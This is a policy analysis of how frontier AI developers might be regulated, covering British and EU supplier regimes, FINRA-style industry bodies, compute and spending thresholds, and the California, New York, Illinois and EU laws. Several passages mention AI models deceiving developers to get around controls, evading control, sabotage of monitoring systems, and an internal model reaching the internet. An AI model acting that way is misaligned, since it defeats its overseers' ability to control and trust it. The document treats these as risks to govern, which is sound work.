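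A narrower proposal is before Congress. Policy Soup's *S. 5358 (119th)* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from August that would give the Council duties regarding AI in the financial sector. The page listed the bill as in committee, and the bill's title concerns how finance uses AI rather than the safety of models in general.

### Critical suppliers in Britain and the European Union

Britain can supervise technology companies without treating them as banks. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if problems with its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company does not need to do any financial business, so the main obstacle in section 113 does not apply.

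The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered cloud businesses owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said that when the same suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

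None of the nine designated companies is a stand-alone AI developer. Google trains frontier models, but the Treasury designated its cloud business. A British bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore relies on a designated company for access to the model, but Anthropic, which develops it, is not designated.

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the designated suppliers. A supplier must report major incidents and test how well its services would withstand a serious disruption. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can stop it from serving financial firms, although that could cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. The regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

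Developers could qualify later. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). An outage at one developer would be dangerous if many firms relied on it, but that figure does not measure how many firms share a developer. The Treasury expects to designate few companies, though the law sets no limit.

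The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. That November, the EU's financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers. The 19 suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

DORA lets the authorities inspect these suppliers and make recommendations to them. A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. For a company with yearly revenue of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €1 million a day. A supplier can reject a recommendation, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

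Both regimes suit outages, and possibly a flaw that misleads many banks at once, but they are poorly suited to wider dangers. A regulator could check that a bank could still process payments if Claude went offline, but it would have no reason to ask whether Claude could help a stranger attack a hospital. A developer with few financial customers could also avoid designation, however dangerous its models were.

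### Does the label promise a rescue?

When a government calls a company systemically important, it signals to lenders that it fears the company's collapse. Lenders may conclude that the government would rescue the company, and so charge it less interest. The company can then take bigger risks, because it keeps the profits while taxpayers may cover the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. For a developer with $100 billion of debt, an interest rate half a percentage point lower would save $500 million a year.

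The US government acknowledges that some firms pose a systemic risk, but it tries to avoid the impression that it would rescue them by not officially recognising any firm as too big to fail. Living wills are meant to make this position believable by showing that a bank could fail without a rescue.

Companies designated under section 113 do not seem to have found the label very valuable. MetLife sued to remove it, and GlobalCapital's *Despite losing Sifi designation, AIG is still too big to fail* describes it as so punitive that GE Capital remade its whole business to escape it. If designation had brought cheap loans worth more than the cost of the rules, both companies would have had good reason to keep it. AI developers might judge it differently, because they need far more outside money to build data centres than an established insurer needs to sell policies.

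Refusing to designate any firm as systemically important would not stop investors from expecting government rescues. AIG had no such designation when the government rescued it in 2008. Investors could expect help for an AI developer because the military uses its models or because the government wants to stay ahead of China.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's computing power. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop, and Sam Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

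The Basel formula also considers this when it scores how hard a bank is to replace. The argument is fair for the failure of a single developer, because customers could move to a competitor if it had enough spare computing power to take them. It is less convincing if investors lose confidence in the whole industry, because the competitors would be short of money at the same time.

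## Supervised industry bodies: the broker-dealer model

Government examiners inspect the largest American banks, but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by stockbrokers, carries out most inspections of stockbrokers. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. In 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the Treasury Secretary all backed a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers.

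### How stockbrokers police one another

A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the SEC and, in nearly all cases, join FINRA, an industry body. Congress first allowed such bodies in 1938 but did not make membership generally compulsory until 1983. FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Members fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading.

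FINRA's rules cover matters such as what a broker may recommend to a retired customer. Its board approves each draft rule, and the SEC normally has to approve it too, after asking for public comment. FINRA examiners visit each firm at least once every four years. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. A firm that disputes the charge gets a hearing before a FINRA panel and can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

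FINRA is a private corporation, but it has much of the power of a licensing agency because membership is compulsory and expulsion puts a firm out of business.

### When the industry writes no rule

Power companies have a similar body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. Congress authorized binding reliability rules in 2005, two years after a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power.

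The SEC and FERC differ in what they can do about a missing rule. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises, so it can write the rule itself. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one if the proposal is inadequate.

An order from FERC is sometimes enough to make NERC act quickly. After gunmen fired on an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. Binding rules on winter weather took much longer. A freeze in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest, and investigators from both organisations urged power companies to prepare their plants for the cold, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to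 more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and at least 210 people died. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather rules six months later. It could have ordered them sooner, so the delay was not only NERC's fault.

### Four plans for frontier AI

Thomas, a law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) in June. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. He said he wanted the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

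Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The article, republished by Claims Journal (2026), describes the plan as partly a response to complaints about improvised measures such as the June export order against Anthropic. Bessent was also concerned about banks. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that in April he had met the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model.

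| Plan | Who belongs | Check before release | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, for now | The body's staff test the model, even one for internal use only | A new agency built from the Commerce Department's AI centre |
| Google | The same line at first, then a test of capabilities | The developer attests that it followed its own published framework | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
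| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach benchmarks that the body sets | A voluntary review of up to 30 days, later a compulsory test | Federal, but he names no agency |
| Bessent | Not public | Not public | The SEC |

Google's plan starts with the lightest requirements. Outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its framework. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls these audits voluntary. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Tests against common standards would come later.

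The plan also limits FARO to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and leaves chatbots' effects on ordinary users to other laws. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would give the body a larger role over time. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

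### Members, governors and rule-writers

Thomas's design is the most detailed. He would have the supervisor, not the members, decide which developers must join, and would let it designate a company that had arranged its business to avoid the threshold. Hassabis would let the body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier developer. This is riskier because members with influence over the benchmarks could help decide which start-ups bear the cost of compliance.

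FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas wants independent governors to have a similar majority of two or three, with staggered terms longer than four years. Only the board could remove its members. He considers this essential because the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent ones. This would keep out people the companies do not respect, but it would also give the companies a veto over who oversees them. On a board with five industry governors, three could reject every candidate known for strictness.

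Thomas would give the supervisor the combined powers of FERC and the SEC over the body's rules. The supervisor could ask the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Every rule the body wrote would need the supervisor's approval. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

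### Appeals, foreign models and open weights

Suppose a developer's new model fails a safety test because it can help someone make a pathogen. Under Thomas's design, the developer and the body's enforcement staff would first try to agree on a remedy, such as stronger safeguards and another test. If they could not agree, the body would hold a formal hearing. The developer could then appeal, first to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

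Thomas sets no deadlines for these appeals. Developers can't deploy a model until it passes, so a long dispute could outlast the model's commercial life. Most developers would probably settle, even those with a good case. That gives the testers a lot of power, which is useful or harmful depending on whether their tests are sound.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or sit on the board. For a closed foreign model, American cloud companies and resellers could offer access only if the body had certified the US version. Open-weight models need a different approach because their developers may have no American business to lose. Thomas would let American companies deploy an open model only if it had been tested at public expense and listed on a public register. A company would also have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards, and would face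 a penalty for a false declaration.

This could work for a hospital or a bank, but it would not stop someone from downloading the weights and running them at home. Thomas accepts this gap but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

### The limit on private power

The Constitution limits how far Congress can let private companies govern their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

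A private body may therefore draft rules if the government has the final say. How much control the government needs is less settled. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the private authority that regulates horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules on its own initiative. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks. A court that took the same view might find that the "ultimate veto" Google describes gives a supervisor too little power.

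Enforcement raises a similar problem. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before it won. A developer could make much the same argument if a private body kept the developer's best model off the market. Prompt review by the supervisor would help answer that argument and would shorten appeals.

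The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free enterprise, objects more broadly that FINRA enforces federal law without the properly appointed officers the Constitution requires, and that an AI body would have the same defect. Courts have let FINRA operate for decades, which weighs against this argument. But the argument matters for Thomas's plan, because the board's freedom from presidential control is both its main attraction and the feature most open to challenge. Thomas also suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. If a court regarded them as federal officers, that would be unlawful, because Congress cannot appoint such officers.

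### Expertise and capture

The practical argument for a private body is that it can hire people who understand the models. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far above a civil servant's salary. The main federal bank regulators already set their own pay scales, and some collect fees from banks, so Thomas goes too far when he says Congress has never given a direct regulator the advantages of a private one. But none of these regulators pays its examiners anything close to $1 million.

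An industry body can fail to police its own members, as FINRA's history shows. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of prices on Nasdaq, a stock market then run by FINRA's predecessor. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in the study they almost never used the odd eighths. A customer who bought a share and immediately sold it back would therefore usually lose at least 25 cents, when the loss could have been 12.5. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the industry body had failed to police its dealers, and made it separate its regulatory work from the running of the market.

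More recent evidence is harder to interpret. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA could have kept more of them out of the business, but the study does not show that a government agency would have done so. The SEC, which is a government agency, also missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud despite receiving detailed warnings for years.

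Congress was disappointed with self-regulation in the securities industry and responded by strengthening the supervisor, the SEC. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how a 1975 law gave the SEC more power to change the self-regulatory bodies' rules and write its own, and how authority gradually moved from those bodies to the agency. An AI body might likewise lose much of its independence and become something close to a government agency.

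Capture would probably be a greater danger in AI than among stockbrokers. No single brokerage matters much to a body with 3,200 members, but an AI body might have only five or six members, and its staff could expect to work for one of them later. Thomas replies that developers want their rivals inspected, so some member will usually favour enforcing any given rule. That may hold for rules that burden one company more than another, but it is less likely for rules that are expensive for everyone.

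He would also reduce the developers' control over the budget by charging companies that supply computing power instead of the developers. If the body employed 300 engineers at $1 million each, a charge of 0.1% on $300 billion of computing would cover their pay. But Google would still be one of the main contributors, through its cloud business.

### Safety agreements between rivals

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a good motive may not excuse them. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

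Companies can also use safety rules against competitors. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the steel companies were not immune from an antitrust suit.

AI developers could share a test for dangerous abilities with fairly little antitrust risk, as long as each decided for itself when to release its model. Agreeing to delay the next generation of models by six months would be much riskier. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. He suggests that, until it does, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which offers limited antitrust protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,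 argues that existing law already gives developers more room to work together than the debate suggests.

Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request in October 2026 as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors.

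The charge is plausible, because a joint slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on training and earn money from their current models for longer. If it also bound newcomers, nobody could overtake them. But they would lose ground to any developer outside the agreement, including Chinese ones. Without an agreement, a developer that slows down may lose its customers. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse with a narrower exemption that expired after a year or two, excluded any discussion of prices and required an official to approve each agreement.

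### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

The Trump administration prepared an executive order calling for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump. By early September officials were considering either a FINRA-style body or voluntary ratings like those for films, according to Politico reporting cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

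On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It adopts the auditing part of Google's plan but lacks FINRA's compulsory membership and penalties, although the text acknowledges that the steps might later become law.

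Earlier that month, Gadinis (2026) had argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. By early December, the administration had given no public sign that it had adopted or formally abandoned the Bessent plan.

In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had drawn the Commerce Department's AI centre closer and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Thomas would build his supervisor around this centre. The supervisor would approve the private body's rules and budget and hear appeals from its decisions, so the White House could influence all three even if the board stayed independent.

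## A new category written for frontier developers

A law must still define which companies have to join a supervised industry body. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each defined which AI developers their laws cover, so they do not have to treat them as railways, newspapers or banks. All four definitions start with the amount of computation used to train a model. A competing proposal would use the amount of money a company spends.

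### Models, uses or companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models or their uses. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, was aimed at models. It would have covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added that the training must have cost at least $100 million. The bill's supporters chose 10^26 as a rough way to cover whatever came after GPT-4 and its competitors. No research showed that models become dangerous at that threshold.

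That same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Models like o1 do better when they use more computing power while answering, but a threshold based on training compute does not include that power. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but was better at coding than many of the leading models.

Even the computation used in training is hard to count. If a training run fails halfway and engineers restart it from a saved copy, they could count the lost computation or leave it out. They face the same choice over the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A model that keeps learning after its release may never finish training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many reasonable answers. Two states could measure the same model differently, and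 a company could choose the method that kept its model under the threshold.

A legislature could define the category by a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a pathogen. But developers would then come under the law only if they tested for the ability and found it, so they could avoid regulation by not testing.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a new training method, an employee might sabotage the system that monitors other models, or a developer might run dozens of small models as a team of agents. A law that covers only models above a certain size would miss all of these.

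Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, as an example of regulation by use. It would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that posted a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A more carefully drafted bill could avoid that result, but their other objection applies to any rule about use. They argue that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that the business using it has little chance of noticing.

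### The billion-dollar trigger

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They also suggest that a legislature could count only spending on computing power.

The main advantage is stability. Five to ten American companies build frontier models, and their budgets change more slowly than their training methods. A regulator can approve drugs one by one because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. But a bank or an AI service can become dangerous overnight if the company running it makes a mistake.

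A company-level law also doesn't have to define a "new model". If developers had to report each new model, someone would have to decide whether last month's version with extra training counted as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling, and report big decisions in between.

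Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a test for which developers belong in the category, but leave open its duties, supervisor and penalties. They say they might disagree with each other about which duties to choose. These could be as light as disclosing how a company trains and tests its models, or as heavy as constant government inspection and a licence for each site, as for a nuclear plant. In between, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions.

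Spending can also be hard to measure. Outsiders can't easily check what a private company spends on research, and its accountants could argue about which salaries count toward "advanced" AI. But tax officials and auditors have long experience settling such disputes, while nobody has similar experience with disputes over how to count synthetic data.

### Shell companies and small companies

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to avoid the category by dividing its work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies. An attempt would also be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. However, their sample text has no rule for adding affiliates' spending together, so a legislature would need to write one.

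The harder objection is that small companies may build dangerous models. Methods spread and get cheaper, so a team with $50 million might one day reproduce what cost a leading company billions. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-level law might then not be enough, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would have risks of their own. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

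Their reply is reasonable if dangers appear first at the largest companies, because a regulator watching those companies would have some time to prepare before others caught up. It fails if a small team finds a cheaper method first.

### Four laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. All three states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The states therefore consider both the model's training compute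 and the company's revenue, the kind of mixture Ball and Ramakrishnan had described as a possible intermediate step.

The EU's AI Act has a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which is defined without regard to revenue. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

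The details of the state laws come from the statutes: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
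|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Extra test for the main duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California, plus a filing every two years on ownership and contacts | As in California, plus a yearly filing and a yearly outside audit | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and document it |
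| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
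| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties on 2 August 2025; fines on 2 August 2026 |

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

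A large developer has to explain in its framework how it tests for such risks and what it does about them. The company writes the framework itself, and the state can fine it for not following it. A company that promises little therefore faces less risk of a fine than one that makes precise commitments. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail".

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an outside auditor, who can read the unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework was strict enough.

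New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill. It would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It could therefore have covered a developer with no revenue. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes added the revenue test, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the largest fine to $3 million.

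The switch from spending to revenue matters for companies that do research for years before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. A company like that could pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger and still not count as large in any of the three states. The revenue test also lags behind fast growth. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

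The filing requirement in New York and Illinois looks a little like a licence, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing. New York State Legislature's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but doesn't let officials reject a company because its model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

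The larger fines are also small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $183 million a day, or $3 million roughly every 24 minutes. In the European Union, a developer with €60 billion in yearly revenue could be fined €1.8 billion. The European Commission can also examine a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release on safety grounds.

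The state laws cover internal use better than the AI Act does. They require large developers to report on the risks of models that only their own staff use, whereas the AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research can therefore largely avoid the European duties.

Even so, the states define a reportable incident narrowly. In most cases, someone must have died or been hurt, or a catastrophe must have happened. An incident without victims counts if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When the internal OpenAI model reached the internet in September 2026, the incident might not have met that definition, though a supervisor would want that kind of early warning.

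### Three developers at the line

Three invented developers show how differently these tests work. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The first developer is a large American company. The second is a small American firm whose efficient model is as good at virology as the large company's. The third is based in Asia and gives its model's weights away online.

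| | Large company | Small firm | Foreign publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 trillion | 40 billion | 250 billion |
| Tokens | 100 trillion | 20 trillion | 80 trillion |
| Training operations | 9 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | $60 billion | $40 million | $200 million |
| Research spending | $25 billion | $90 million | $700 million |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | All duties | No duties | Basic duties, but no fines |
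| **EU systemic-risk class** | In | Out, unless designated | In |
| **$1 billion spending trigger** | In | Out | Out |

The large company is above every line, and no choice of test changes that.

The small firm trains with less than a twentieth of the computation in the states' threshold, so their laws don't cover it, however skilled it is at virology. The European Commission could still designate its model, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was. Without designation, the firm would have only the AI Act's lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models, such as technical documentation.

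The firm's position in Europe also depends on how it counts. Suppose it used another 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and 4 × 10^24 to write synthetic data. The AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data in the total:

4.8 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.08 × 10^25

That puts the model just over the European threshold. Without the synthetic data, the total would be 6.8 × 10^24, which is below it. The state laws mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not synthetic data.

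The foreign publisher is a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one. It has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's law applies to models deployed in the state, and New York State Legislature's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) defines deploying to include making a model available for copying, so a download in Albany probably counts. But the main fines in the state laws apply only to large developers. If the publisher belonged to a big internet group, the group's revenue would count toward the publisher's size, and the publisher would have all the duties of a large developer.

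The publisher's model was trained with well over 10^25 floating-point operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Act exempts many open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A foreign developer of such a model must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could fine the publisher, though it might struggle to collect from a company with no European assets. A recall order would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

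The state laws do not apply to anyone who takes those weights and removes the safeguards. They cover only developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

A company might also avoid California's law by splitting up. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and a sister company continues with another 0.8 × 10^26. The finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but neither company used 10^26 itself. California's law adds together affiliates' revenue but, read literally, not their computing power. A court might still treat the two companies as one developer. Splitting up is less likely to work in New York and Illinois because they count a group "acting in concert" as one person.

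California expected its definitions to become outdated, so its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change them, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must favor tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. The compute threshold is easy to apply before training but hard for outsiders to verify. The legislature would still have to pass any change. In SB 53, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need another law.

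### Drafts in Congress

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent of the state laws, and most federal drafts would override at least part of them. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

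The Senate negotiators were considering stronger rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In mid-September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Cruz said that month that his committee might vote on a bill, but he had already cancelled one such session before the August recess.

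A different draft bill, 37 pages long, began to circulate on LinkedIn in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold used in Europe, and that it repeats the states' $500 million revenue test. The Commerce Department would be the regulator, and outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days if it seemed about to cause mass harm.

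The court's role is a clear improvement on what happened in June, when a letter shut down Fable 5 without a judge seeing it first. States could no longer make rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations, but would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

The draft's origins are uncertain. The person who posted it cited a Politico Pro report that it was Anthropic's, but the document never mentions the company. It has no sponsor or bill number, its findings section is empty, and several penalties are still blank.

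### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's public proposals have become stricter over the year. In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than California and New York by requiring regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The risk reports would come at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

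In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined a law that would also apply before a model was finished. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this law a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

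If a model like that finished training on 1 March, the company's researchers could begin using it for AI development between 30 April and 30 May. They could keep using older models in the meantime, so the delay would be less of a burden than stopping work. Under the state laws, by contrast, a developer could use a new model to improve its successor for three months before sending in a summary of the risks.

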